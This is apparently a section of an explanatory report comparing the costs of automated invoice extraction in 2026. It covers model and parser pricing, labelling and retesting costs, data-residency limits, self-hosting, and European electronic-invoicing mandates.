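Small models became much cheaper in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at OpenAI's half-price batch rate. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.05 and $0.25 on similar terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens, ten times as much as Haiku 5.5.

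However, the cost of reading a page with Haiku fell by less than 90%, because newer models can use about three times as many tokens for an image as Haiku 4.5, which uses at most 1,568. The image of a large page costs up to 0.16 cents on Haiku 4.5 and up to 0.05 cents on Haiku 5.5, about 70% less.

Prices have risen for some customers who always move to the latest model. GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input and $30 for output in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Pricing*. GPT-6 Astra launched in September at $10 and $50 (Yotta Labs, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra later cost $8 and $40. At Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still cost $0.10 and $0.40 in October, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)*, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 and $2.50.

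Parser prices have changed much less. AWS (2021) announced a price in several regions of $0.015 per page for extracting tables, falling to $0.01 above a million pages a month. Five years later, its US price is the same.

### New document types and withdrawn models

A company that adds purchase orders or customs forms needs labelled test documents under any approach. If labelling one document takes five minutes at $30 an hour, labelling 200 test documents costs $500. A trained model might need another 2,000 labelled documents for each type, which would cost $5,000, or $50,000 for ten types.

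Vendors have reduced this difference. Fresche Solutions, a software firm, says Microsoft's custom models can train on five to ten sample files, although a set that small can cover only a few layouts. For general-purpose models, Google Cloud's *Document AI release notes* describe a preview feature that drafts a schema from one sample document for the user to correct.

Computing is usually a minor part of the cost of fine-tuning. In 2025, Google Cloud charged $46.39 an hour, including the machines, for fine-tuning generative models in Document AI. A ten-hour job would have cost $464, less than labelling 200 documents.

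A company also has to retest its system when a provider replaces a model. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for shutdown. It has also closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI withdraws the models they are based on. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its invoices must therefore find a replacement, although it can reuse its labelled examples.

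Running 1,200 invoices through GPT-6.2 Sol for a new test costs $18. Most of the cost of the test is in examining the differences and adjusting the prompt. If this takes an engineer two days at $600 a day, two model changes a year cost $2,400. Spread over 100,000 invoices a year, that is 2.4 cents each, more than Sol's processing fee. An open model on the company's own servers changes only when the company chooses, but someone has to maintain those servers.

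### Limits on where documents may go

Invoices can contain names, addresses and bank details. European data-protection law restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, and some companies' contracts are stricter. These limits may rule out the cheapest service.

Keeping processing in one region often costs little. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing of its recent models, Anthropic charges 10% more for processing only in the US, and Google Cloud charges about 10% more for Gemini outside its global service. On GPT-6.2 Sol, a 10% surcharge adds $150 a year for 100,000 invoices and $15,000 for 10 million. Availability can be a greater problem than price. For example, AWS offers its new Textract Insights service in only two US regions.

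If documents can't leave the company's premises, it can use only self-hosted models or software such as Microsoft's disconnected containers, which run without connecting to its cloud. Microsoft's *Accelerate information extraction from documents* lists yearly plans for ready-made parsers of 1.2 million and 6 million pages. A company with 100,000 one-page invoices would use only a twelfth of the smaller plan. In the worked example, moving from an API to self-hosting adds $110,000 to the fixed cost, which is $1.10 per invoice for 100,000 invoices and about one cent per invoice for 10 million.

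### Electronic invoices that need no reading

A structured electronic invoice is a data file with labelled fields. If McWilliam Piping sent one, the accounting software would receive $1,533.14 already marked as the total, without OCR or a model. An ordinary PDF attached to an email isn't a structured invoice, but some standard formats embed the data in a PDF, so software should check for embedded data before reading the page.

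Several European countries now require such invoices between businesses:

| Country | Rules in force by late 2026 | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Mandatory for most domestic invoices since 2019 | – |
| Belgium | Mandatory for most domestic invoices since January 2026 | – |
| Poland | Phased in from February 2026, starting with the largest companies | Smallest businesses in 2027 |
| France | All businesses must be able to receive them, and large and mid-sized ones must issue them, from September 2026 | Smaller businesses must issue them from September 2027 |
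| Germany | Businesses must be able to receive them since January 2025 | Duty to issue them phased in from 2027 |

EU rules will extend structured invoicing to cross-border trade between businesses in July 2030. Until then, many foreign invoices will still arrive as PDFs, as will those from smaller suppliers in France and Germany. Employees will also keep submitting paper receipts.

Structured data removes reading errors, but clerks still have to find missing order numbers and choose accounts. The company also pays for software or a network connection to receive the files.

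A company that expects more electronic invoices should calculate the break-even point from its future volume of PDFs and scans. At 10 million invoices a year, the in-house model in the example costs $50,000 less than GPT-6.2 Sol. If 70% of those invoices become electronic, only 3 million PDFs and scans remain, and the in-house model costs $41,000 more.
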